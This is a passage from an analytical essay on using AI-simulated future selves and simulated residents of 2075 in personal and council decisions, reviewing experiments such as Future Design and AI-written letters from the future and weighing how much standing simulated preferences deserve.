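
Two letters in Jeon and colleagues' paper suggest how a model's version of the future can differ from a person's own. One participant, who wrote their own reply from 2027, reported that things had not gone as smoothly as planned, that the goal was probably another two years off and that they still had no partner. In the reply GPT-4o wrote for a would-be journalist, the future self is a second-year reporter who is happy, regrets nothing and is excited about what comes next. The contrast proves little by itself because these are two different people, but the prompt had told the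 model to describe a life that "aligns with their goals", while also keeping it realistic.

A simulated future self can also describe grim events without evidence. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter asked a chatbot based on their survey answers about its regrets. It produced a story in which the reporter had neglected their mother to finish a first book, and she had died before it came out.

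Most of the steering, however, is deliberate and optimistic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed only futures in which the choice had worked out, because imagining bad futures can distress people, according to Science News. They also had to decide what counts as working out, and their avatars describe achievements, financial security, happy relationships, and a sense of purpose. Those are reasonable ingredients of a good life, but a user who wants to work less and fish more may meet an older self with a more successful career than they want.

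Other designers might have worse motives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that partners with certain employers and generates its most vivid older selves for jobs with them. Bias can also enter unintentionally. Science News describes preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and seek stability. If an older self gave a young woman the more cautious advice in her own voice, she might well mistake it for her own good sense.

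Unlike with the council, the user here supplies most of the instructions for a simulation of herself, and the older self confirms that her hopes were right. Participants in the first *Future You* study noted that their older self's life was different but its values and beliefs seemed the same as theirs. Pataranutaporn and colleagues welcome this as a sign that a person's core identity can survive great change. Present-value anchoring would also produce this similarity, since the system built the older self from the younger one's goals.

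### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for them and picking the best. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. She may therefore rate the same life very differently before and after having the child.

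Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied that she can treat this ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. She can find out how people like her have rated life as a parent and give each rating a probability. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he adds that she should give some weight to the values of her other selves as well as her present ones. In a simple version with two selves,

value of a choice = w × present rating + (1 − w) × expected later rating

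where w is the weight she gives to her present self. Suppose the councillor now rates life as a parent at 40 and life without children at 60, and expects to go on rating the childless life at 60. Among parents like her, 70% rate their lives at 90 and 30% at 20, an average of 69. If she weighs her two selves equally, parenthood scores 54.5 and she stays childless. If she gives her present self a weight of only 0.2, parenthood scores 63.2 and she has the child.

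A simulated older self could distort this sum. If she talks only to a version of herself who is a contented mother, she may replace the average of 69 with 90, and parenthood then comes out ahead by 65 to 60 with equal weights. Also talking to an equally contented childless version would be fairer, but she would still not hear from the 30% who rate parenthood at 20.

Paul objects to relying on other people's ratings because the chooser then no longer decides from her own point of view. A simulated older self has the same problem, since the model's information about parenthood comes from other people's writing. The chooser is still relying on their reports, but she is less likely to notice because the simulation answers in the first person and may even have her voice.

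The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that more information, from a chatbot or anyone else, often doesn't address what makes a choice hard. According to Science News, she argues that in a truly hard choice neither option is better overall, and the chooser has to commit to being one kind of person. She is developing a chatbot with exercises that take hours. In one, users work through how each option might turn out well or badly, and they may end up deciding to wait.

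### Letting the older person grade it

Nobody has yet asked people who reached the simulated age whether the simulation was accurate. Jeon and colleagues could be among the first, because their experiment ran from May to July 2024 and simulated participants as they would be in 2027. The would-be journalist, for example, will soon know whether the letter described the right job.

A proper study would ask each young participant's simulated older self specific questions about work, home, values and regrets, and record the answers. For comparison, it would also record the participant's own predictions and a forecast of no change. Suppose a participant rates the importance of her career at 9 out of 10 today, her simulated older self rates it at 8.7, and she rates it at 6 when she is sixty. The simulation has captured 0.3 points of a 3-point change, so its anchoring score is 0.9.

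The study should randomly assign half of the participants to read their simulation now and keep the other half's sealed until later. If 65% of the readers and 50% of those whose simulations were sealed end up in the career the model described, the model was right about half of the people it could not influence. The extra 15 percentage points would be the effect of reading the simulation.

When each person reaches the age that was simulated, she should read two statements, one from her own simulated self and one from a similar participant's, without knowing which is which. A warm letter about hard work and supportive friends fits almost anyone, so recognising herself in her own statement is weak evidence that the simulation was accurate unless she also rejects the other one.

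Keeping in touch with participants for thirty years to check a simulation's accuracy would be difficult. Van Gelder and colleagues were missing answers from 88 of their 321 students after only six months. People whose lives went badly may also be the least likely to reply, which would make an optimistic simulation look more accurate than it was.

Surveys that have followed the same people for decades offer a quicker test. A researcher could simulate a person's older self from the answers they gave at thirty in the 1990s, then compare it with the answers they give at sixty today. Leakage would give a current model an unfair advantage, so if it still failed to predict how these people changed, there would be little reason to trust its account of the councillor at seventy-nine.

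## Do messages from imagined future generations change what people decide?

A simulated older self speaks for one person, who has an obvious reason to listen. Most people alive in 2075 will be strangers to today's voters, and people tried to speak for such strangers before chatbots could. The best-known method is Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others have developed in Japan since the early 2010s. Some participants in a meeting form an imaginary future generation and speak as people of a later time. AI-written messages from the future copy this method but use a model instead of participants to speak for future people.

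### A game played by generations

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues ran the first laboratory test, with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology (*Negotiating with the future*, 2016). Groups of three played in sequence, each standing for a generation. The first group had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 and 2,700 yen and agree how to share the money. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for all later groups. If it took the smaller sum, the next group faced the same options. Saijo gives the amounts as $36, $27 and $9 (*Future Design*, 2018). Five groups that always took the larger sum would receive $36, $27, $18, $9 and nothing, or $90 in total, while five that always took the smaller one would receive $135.

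In seven of the twelve chains of groups, one student in each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although this student's pay depended on the present group's choice, like everyone else's. The smaller sum was chosen by 21 of the 35 groups with this imaginary future person (60%), compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28%). The instructions called the generations "subgroups", so talk of duty to descendants cannot explain the difference.

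Taking the smaller sum costs a group $9 and saves each later group $9. Suppose a group values money for the next group at 1/(1 + r) of its own, money for the one after that at 1/(1 + r)², and so on without end. The saving is then worth

9/(1 + r) + 9/(1 + r)² + 9/(1 + r)³ + … = 9/r

which equals the $9 cost when r is 1. If a generation lasts 30 years, that is a discount rate of about 2.3% a year, according to a calculation that Saijo reports. A group that discounts the future less steeply than this should take the smaller sum.

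The sixty groups in the experiment were not independent, because each could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen. In the five ordinary chains, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 of the five groups took the smaller sum. In the seven chains with an imaginary future person, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 did. If the imaginary person had no effect, dividing the twelve chains at random into sets of five and seven would give a gap this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

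The role seems to have mattered most where students were less generous. Groups without it took the smaller sum only if all three members were "pro-social", meaning they preferred an equal split in a separate questionnaire. Adding the role led mixed groups to take the smaller sum too. The other two members of these groups also argued for the smaller sum more often than members of ordinary groups did.

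### Where the role worked and where it didn't

Researchers have repeated the comparison elsewhere, and Saijo's review collects the results.

| Experiment | Chose the sustainable option without the role | With one imaginary future person |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Kochi | 28% | 60% |
| Residents of Dhaka, Bangladesh | 31% | 29% |
| Residents of Bogra, a rural area of Bangladesh | 74% | 86% |
| Japanese adults, on postponing a public debt burden | 72% | 88% |

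The role made no difference in Dhaka. The researchers then tried a version in which all three members first chose as the next generation and afterwards as themselves, with a majority vote if the two choices differed. In this version, 85% chose the sustainable option. A somewhat larger share of participants were pro-social in this separate experiment than in the earlier one (28% compared with 20%), which may account for a little of the increase.

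The evidence from Japanese towns is more detailed than these controlled or nearly controlled comparisons, but weaker. Between late 2015 and March 2016, the town of Yahaba held five workshops on its long-term vision for 2060. Two teams of residents planned as people of the present, and two imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The present-day teams asked for shorter nursery waiting lists and more care homes. The imaginary future teams, who wore festival coats to help them stay in role, proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to the writer Kenji Miyazawa, who had climbed it. In interviews six months later, several members of these teams called thinking as a future person "a joy" and said they still did it.

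Four teams are too few to tell how much of the contrast came from the role and how much from who was in each team. In 2017 the town held another series, in which 26 residents discussed public buildings and housing first as themselves and then as people of the future. Their priorities changed, but every team followed the same order, so some of the change may have come from discussing the subject a second time.

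The method's best-known practical success also comes from Yahaba. Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, reports that residents who had taken part proposed a rise in their own water rates, which the town later introduced. But Saijo mentions in an earlier review that the town had already spent seven years running ordinary workshops on its water supply, without imaginary future people. Participants in those workshops had also come to think it unreasonable to expect cheap, reliable water at no cost to themselves. Playing the role of future people may have contributed to the proposal, but it can't fully explain it.

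In workshops about a new city hall in Matsumoto, participants who played future people discounted the future less afterwards, while the other participants did not change. But the future group had also filled in a timeline of the city from 1960 to 2060. Saijo points out that the workshops needed a third group, which filled in the timeline without playing the role, to separate the effect of the role from that of the timeline.

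### A letter from your child in 2050

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), is the most careful test of an AI version. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and randomly assigned American parents of children aged 15 or under to one of three groups. Each parent could read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. The control group got both as a bullet-point report, the second group got them as letters GPT-4 had written from a stranger living in 2050, and the third got them as letters from their own child.

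For the third group, parents entered the child's name, age, gender and location and chose an avatar. In the sample letters, "Pat", who is 35 and lives in Boston, describes a wedding. In the good future it takes place under newly grown trees, and in the bad one it is indoors because of air quality alerts. Pat's letters are otherwise almost the same as the stranger's, so the experiment tested light personalisation.

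The main analysis covered 1,654 parents. Except for the donations, the figures are averages on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from their child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Support for the climate policies | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Gave a $0.50 bonus to a tree-planting charity | 46.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| How likely the good future seemed | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |

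Both letters clearly increased empathy, but neither had a detectable effect on policy support or donations, and the letter from the parent's own child did no better than the stranger's. For policy support, the 95% confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about 0.2 points. The donation result is less conclusive because the letters could have reduced giving by two percentage points or raised it by nine or ten.

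The control group read a report on the same two futures, one with smog and failing power grids and the other with recovering forests. Because every group read something, the experiment shows that a letter added little to a vivid report, but not how a letter compares with reading nothing. Support was also already high, which left little room for it to rise.

Among these parents, each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for the policies. If empathy caused that support, the stranger's letter, which raised empathy by 0.63 points, should have raised support by about 0.33 points (0.63 × 0.52), well outside the confidence interval. Perhaps parents who already favour climate policy also feel more for people in 2050, and making someone feel more does not change their politics. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, and parents who thought it unlikely supported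 the policies less, which may have cancelled some of the gain. That link is too weak to explain all of the missing gain, and Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this part of the analysis in advance.

### The parents who stopped reading

Powdthavee and colleagues recruited 3,000 parents, and 2,422 remained after checks for inattention and fraud. They then removed the 768 who had not opened both scenarios, which left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the 2,422 were split evenly, about 807 per group, then 82% of the report group stayed in the analysis but only 59% of the child group did.

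Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start. Removing people for what they do afterwards can make the groups differ, even if the researchers planned the rule in advance, as they did here. Suppose each group begins with 400 keen parents, who rate the policies 6.5, and 400 others, who rate them 5. Only the others give up reading, 150 of them on the report and 300 on the letter. Even if the letter changes nobody's mind, the average rating among those left will be 5.9 for the report and 6.2 for the letter.

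If the real dropouts followed this pattern, the letters did even worse than reported, and some of the gain in empathy may not be real. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if parents who already agreed with the letters saw no need to finish them. The parents who remained in each group were similar in politics, income and education, which is somewhat reassuring, but those traits don't show how patient or interested they were. Measuring the outcomes of everyone assigned to each group, whatever they read, would fix the problem, but Powdthavee and colleagues report no such comparison.

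### Why might a role work when a letter doesn't?

No study here gave some people a future role and others a letter before the same decision, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

People who play a role have to come up with the arguments themselves, and may convince themselves by doing so. The Dhaka results fit this, since one speaker had no effect but sustainable choices were common when everyone took the role. So does a trial in 63 countries, cited by Powdthavee and colleagues, in which writing a letter *to* future generations was among the most effective ways of raising support for climate policy. However, the students in Kochi who only listened to an imaginary future person also argued more for the smaller sum. Being addressed by someone in the room may have an effect that reading a letter lacks, and it is unclear whether a chatbot would work more like the person or the letter.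 ChatGPT played a visitor from 2050 in the Korean plastics workshops, but participants were discussing a treaty rather than dividing money.

Group discussion looks like a weaker explanation. Saijo's 2018 review describes a field study in Nepal in which groups of three made choices before and after discussing the game, and the discussion made hardly any difference. In a Japanese experiment on forest policy, people's preferences shifted before any debate, after they wrote advice to people living thirty years earlier. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) reached the conclusion in their title, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, using a version of the game in which each person decides alone.

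The decisions also differed in how clearly people could see what a sacrifice would achieve. A group that takes the smaller sum knows how much it gives up and how much the next group gains. A parent who backs a climate policy is one citizen among millions, and fifty cents for tree planting will not bring about the future in the letter. People may be more willing to make a sacrifice when they can see that it works. They may also behave better when they expect to have to explain themselves. In another experiment in Nepal, the share choosing the sustainable option was 64% ordinarily and 85% when researchers passed participants' reasons on to later groups.

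The role may work less well than the published figures suggest. Small studies with striking results are easier to publish than those that find nothing, and the laboratory result rests on twelve chains. Much of the evidence comes from Saijo and a circle of collaborators, though he also reports failures, including the one in Dhaka and an experiment that gave some voters an extra vote on behalf of a child. In that experiment, many of the voters without a child's vote switched to the option that favoured themselves. In the 2025 review, he adds that the method may not transfer well to countries with different traditions of government, and that its long-term effects need more study.

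A council could test several of these explanations at once by randomly assigning residents to read or write a letter from 2075, alone or in a group, and then giving everyone the same choice with the same money at stake. If writers chose differently from readers but groups did not differ from individuals, taking the role of a future person would be a more likely cause than being in a group.

### Represented, or only persuaded?

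*The Promise of Future Design* describes imaginary future persons as "proxies for members of future generations". That description fits the laboratory game, where the later groups were real students who would obviously prefer more money. An imaginary future person who argued that the current group should take the smaller sum was arguing for something those students wanted.

The Yahaba residents who played future residents knew only what their neighbours knew, and they came up with the nature park themselves. If playing the role changed a decision, that would show it had influenced the people in the room, but actual future residents might still want something else.

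Researchers could tell the difference by changing the game so that later groups gained when the present group took the larger sum. A good representative would then argue for the larger sum. If groups with an imaginary future person still took the smaller one, the role would have led them to make a sacrifice that helped no one. The coastal town could run a similar test by telling some imaginary residents of 2075 that the wall costs today's taxpayers more, and telling others that relocation does. If both groups favour whichever plan costs today's taxpayers more, their answers reflect a belief that people today should make sacrifices, and give the council little reason to choose one plan over the other.

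The climate letters would fail a similar test. In the good future, Pat calls the income tax rise "such a small price to pay". In the bad one, Pat blames fossil fuel companies. No parent received a letter from a child who found the taxes too high, although some real adults of 2050 will probably think so. If donations had risen, the experiment would have shown that a child's voice can help win support for a policy the researchers had chosen, but not what children will think of that policy.

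People's generosity also depends on which future people they have in mind. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments based on the Kochi game, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People chose the sustainable option more often when future members of their own group would benefit, and the selfish option more often when future outsiders would benefit. This held for groups the researchers had made up and for Japanese and Chinese nationals, and people's sense of responsibility for future generations partly explained it.

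The town's residents in 2075 will include both grandchildren of today's residents and people who move there later. Participants may accept a higher tax if the official asks them to speak for "our grandchildren" than if she asks them to speak for whoever lives there then, even though the same people will need protection from the sea.

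## How much weight should a simulated preference have in a decision?

Suppose the official has taken every precaution with her prompts, and the council is about to decide on the wall with a hundred statements from simulated residents of 2075 to consider. The councillors could do any of the following, each of which gives the simulation more weight than the last: ignore the statements, read them out to start a discussion, treat the 70% in favour of relocation as an estimate of what residents will want, promise a published reply to the complaints, or count the statements as a vote. The choice depends partly on how accurate the simulation is, but even an accurate one would not give anyone the standing to speak for those residents.

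### What makes someone a representative?

*The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) defines representing people as making them "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the senses of the word that Pitkin distinguished. A representative may be authorised through a recognised process such as an election. She may be accountable to the people she represents, who can remove her or demand an explanation. She may resemble them or act in their interest. She may also be a symbol of them, but only if they accept her as one.

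| | Elected councillor | AI agent of a living tenant | Simulated resident of 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Voters chose her | The tenant set it up | The council set it up |
| Accountability | Voters can remove her | The tenant can correct it or switch it off | Nobody from 2075 can object before the vote |
| Resemblance | Voters can judge | The tenant can compare its answers with her own | Nobody can compare |
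| Acting in their interest | Voters can judge | The tenant can judge | Engineers can judge some of it, such as safety from floods |

The simulated resident does best in the last row. Pitkin writes that the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought interests had an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality", so someone could represent an interest without following anybody's wishes. On that view, a simulated resident could represent the town's long-term interest in staying dry, but an engineer could probably do it better. Pitkin herself also wanted the people being represented to be capable of judgment, with wishes that are "potentially there and potentially relevant". On a generous reading, this is true of people in 2075, but their wishes can't restrain a representative in 2026.

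Some human representatives also lack formal ties to the people they speak for. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes legislators who feel responsible for people outside their districts, who cannot vote in their elections. A councillor could speak for the people of 2075 in the same way. Her colleagues could question her motives, and her reputation would suffer if she made foolish claims. If a chatbot makes foolish claims, colleagues can question only the official who wrote its prompt.

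A simulated resident could also become a representative without anyone deciding that it should. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that audiences make a person an informal representative of a group by how they treat that person, for instance by relying on that person's word about what the group wants or by attributing their statements to the group. Salkin distinguishes this from authorisation. The town's clerk would give the simulated resident this status by writing "residents of 2075 prefer relocation" in the minutes.

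### Neglecting future people and getting them wrong

*The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) distinguishes two ways of failing future generations. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or self-serving intent. Negligence means giving those interests too little consideration. This can happen because nobody raises them, because policymakers do not find out a policy's later effects, or because policymakers know the effects but go ahead under pressure from voters or interest groups.

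A simulation is most useful when nobody has raised an issue. It is much less useful when people neglect an issue deliberately, since councillors who already know that the wall will drain the school budget can ignore a simulated complaint as easily as an accountant's warning. It may also misrepresent people who were previously neglected, by attaching a name and a life story to a wrong guess about what they want.

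People can try to supply the missing view themselves. The political theorist Robert Goodin suggests that citizens imagine themselves in other people's positions and ask, "What would they say about this proposal?" *Democratic Deliberation Within* describes this as making people "imaginatively present" in the minds of those who deliberate, as a way to involve millions who can't all talk to one another. Setälä considers such inner deliberation a "rather poor substitute" for talking with real people, but future generations can only be imagined. A language model can do some of the imagining for the councillors. It's uncertain whether that helps, because the Future Design experiments suggest that the effort of taking the role may be part of what changes people's decisions.

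Others would give future people seats in parliament. In the 1990s the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some for representatives elected by the environmental sustainability lobby, as a proxy for voters not yet born. The lobby would then gain extra seats for its own opinions, which may differ from those of future people. Setälä describes a proposal by Michael MacKenzie that avoids favouring a lobby. A second chamber of randomly selected citizens would examine every bill, using a statement of its effects on later generations, and could delay its passage.

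From 2001 to 2006, Israel's Knesset had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation. The post was abolished after one parliamentary term. The official reason was doubt about whether the commissioner could legitimately represent future generations, but Setälä suggests that the real reason may have been that some of the commissioner's views conflicted with strong present interests. A simulated commissioner would be easier to dismiss as illegitimate, and its views would be much easier to adjust when they conflicted with those interests.

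### AI agents whose principals are alive

A principal is the person an agent acts for. Several research groups have built AI agents for living principals, and their results give a rough upper limit on what to expect from agents without a living principal.

César Hidalgo introduced augmented democracy in 2018 as the idea that software agents could help citizens take part in more decisions than they have time for. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict citizens' policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political leaning.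 Four of the models were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to do better than assuming that each person always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side.

All six models, which are now old, were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. An assembly of such agents would therefore misstate some citizens' wishes more often than others', though an affected citizen could at least notice the errors. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that researchers can evaluate a personal digital twin against preferences its owner has expressed.

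*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* uses a different standard, under which a representative is good if it leads the group to an equally acceptable outcome, even if its words differ from the person's. The data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, they wrote opinions on a political question, criticised an AI mediator's draft consensus statement and received a revised one. The researchers trained models on some participants' criticisms and had them write criticisms for others. When the trained models replaced one or all members of a group, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all.

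However, a model produced the agreement scores, and the participants did not rate the new statements. The researchers also noticed that the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing a group's lone dissenter with a simulated representative might leave the outcome unchanged only because the mediator would have ignored her too. The paper says its representatives are for simulation and are not "substitutes for human accountability".

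*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in discussions while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and writes opinions from its notes. Users can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

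There are signs that the agents were not usually right, though they may have been. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic (0.649). This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Corrections also did not carry over to similar discussions that the agent had already joined, so a busier agent would leave its user more mistakes to find.

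*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real people. In it, 746 Americans helped to divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. They spoke for themselves in a discussion with AI agents playing other people, sent an agent to speak for them after an interview, or gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget. According to the abstract, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and people speaking for themselves. That figure matches one questionnaire, but on the direct ratings above the share is a little over half.

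Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues also ran thousands of discussions in which the people being represented were simulated too. The final budget came closer to the wishes of those who told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. People who are good at instructing an agent could therefore gain more influence than people who are not.

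The council would decide how long-winded and stubborn the agents representing the residents of 2075 are. Those residents could not give interviews to base the agents on, notice that the agents had conceded too much, or withdraw them. Low and colleagues similarly criticize simulations in general because their subjects cannot see, sanction or correct them. The few revisions on their website show that a right to object does little by itself. But corrections from eight people still told the researchers something about how the agents fail, and the residents of 2075 will provide none until the wall is fifty years old. Grading by future people, as MacAskill and John propose, would come too late to change the vote.

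### Would the public accept it?

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either a person or an AI system carried out organising tasks. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, three of which were randomly assigned to AI. When AI did the task, respondents were less willing to join the discussion and expected it to be of lower quality. Both differences were modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively.

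People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no such reluctance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry about a new divide, in which people who distrust AI withdraw from public discussions. In the town, a tenant who hears that simulated neighbours will feature in the public meeting might stay at home, and the council's attempt to include absent people would then have kept away someone who would otherwise have come.

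The survey asked about AI as an organiser. People may well be more resistant to a machine that stands in for citizens, though they might also come to accept it with experience. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants were evenly split between preferring an agent and preferring a discussion with other people, but 80% were at least moderately worried about others manipulating such a system. Even if today's public accepted simulated preferences, it couldn't consent on behalf of people who will live in 2075.

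### Five possible weights

The case for giving simulated preferences no role is strongest when better evidence is available. The council can interview tenants, ask engineers about floods and invite children who will be middle-aged in 2075. A simulation adds only the appearance of more testimony, and Salkin describes how quickly an audience can start to rely on it. But somebody will speak for the future anyway. Politicians often say what "our grandchildren" will want, usually without explaining how they reached that conclusion, whereas a council can publish a prompt and let opponents rewrite it.

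Simulated statements don't need to be nearly as accurate when they are used to prompt discussion. Even a poor proxy may then do more good than ignoring the people it stands for, because living people can check any concern it raises. The main danger is that the proxy displaces real participation, as a student at the Empty Chair trial feared. None of the trials measured whether this happens.

A council that treats the output as an estimate has to decide how far the estimate should change its mind. Suppose the councillors' own guess is that 45% of residents in 2075 will favour relocation, and that such guesses are typically wrong by 15 points. If neither source leans in a particular direction and their errors are unrelated, the best combination gives the simulation a weight of

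weight = (error of the guess)² ÷ [(error of the guess)² + (error of the simulation)²]

If the simulation's typical error is 9 points, its weight is 225 ÷ (225 + 81), or about 0.74, and combining its 70% with the guess of 45% gives about 63%. If its typical error is 30 points, the weight is 0.2 and the combined figure is 50%. The argument for this use is that a simulation with a known error is ordinary evidence, which it would be wasteful to ignore. For 2075, however, nobody knows the error, so the assumed error determines whether the council sees a clear majority or a tie. The simulation may also lean towards present values or the instructor's wishes, and the formula does not allow for that.

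Advice that the council must answer carries more weight, because councillors can no longer read a complaint and forget it. This addresses negligence in which everyone knows about a future cost and nobody deals with it. However, the council might commission complaints that are easy to answer, or its staff might spend weeks replying to grievances that a model invented. Setälä argues that claims on behalf of future people should face scrutiny in an inclusive discussion, and the town could adapt this by having randomly chosen residents decide which concerns the council must answer.

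The best argument for a simulated vote is that people who will live with the wall for decades have no other way to stop a council that knows their interests and overrides them. But in practice, whoever wrote the prompt would control that vote. Suppose nine councillors favour relocation by five to four, and the majority writes the instructions for a tenth, simulated seat. The result becomes six to four. Before, one councillor in the majority could have reversed the decision by changing her mind, but now she could only produce a tie.

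The number of seats would be arbitrary too. One seat would underrepresent everyone who will ever live in the town, but if each of them counted equally, they would always outvote the living. Setälä notes that considering the interests of everyone affected is a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about self-government. A council can accept that principle without giving future residents votes that somebody else would cast for them.

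### What the council could do with its hundred statements

| Whose simulated preference | Heaviest weight it could bear | What the council would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants nobody surveyed | An estimate with stated error | Interview some at random and correct the figure |
| Seasonal workers | A prompt, until enough of them have answered | Take the questions to the workers themselves |
| The family that gave the seafront | A prompt | Look for the same concern in the letters |
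| Residents of 2075 | A prompt, plus a reply to concerns that living people endorse | Investigate the reasons and leave the 70% out of the minutes |

Simulated preferences could deserve more weight if the tenants used their own agents. If a tenant who works nights sent an agent to the meeting after it had interviewed her, and the next morning read what it had said, the council would have good reason to treat its points as hers, though it should still let her vote for herself.

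For 2075, the useful part of the output is the complaint about the school budget. The official could strip out the names and life stories and ask the engineers about the upkeep. If the cost would force cuts to the schools, the council owes its residents a public answer, even if only one simulated resident complained. If the engineers find that the upkeep is affordable, the council should set the complaint aside, however many of the hundred statements repeat it.
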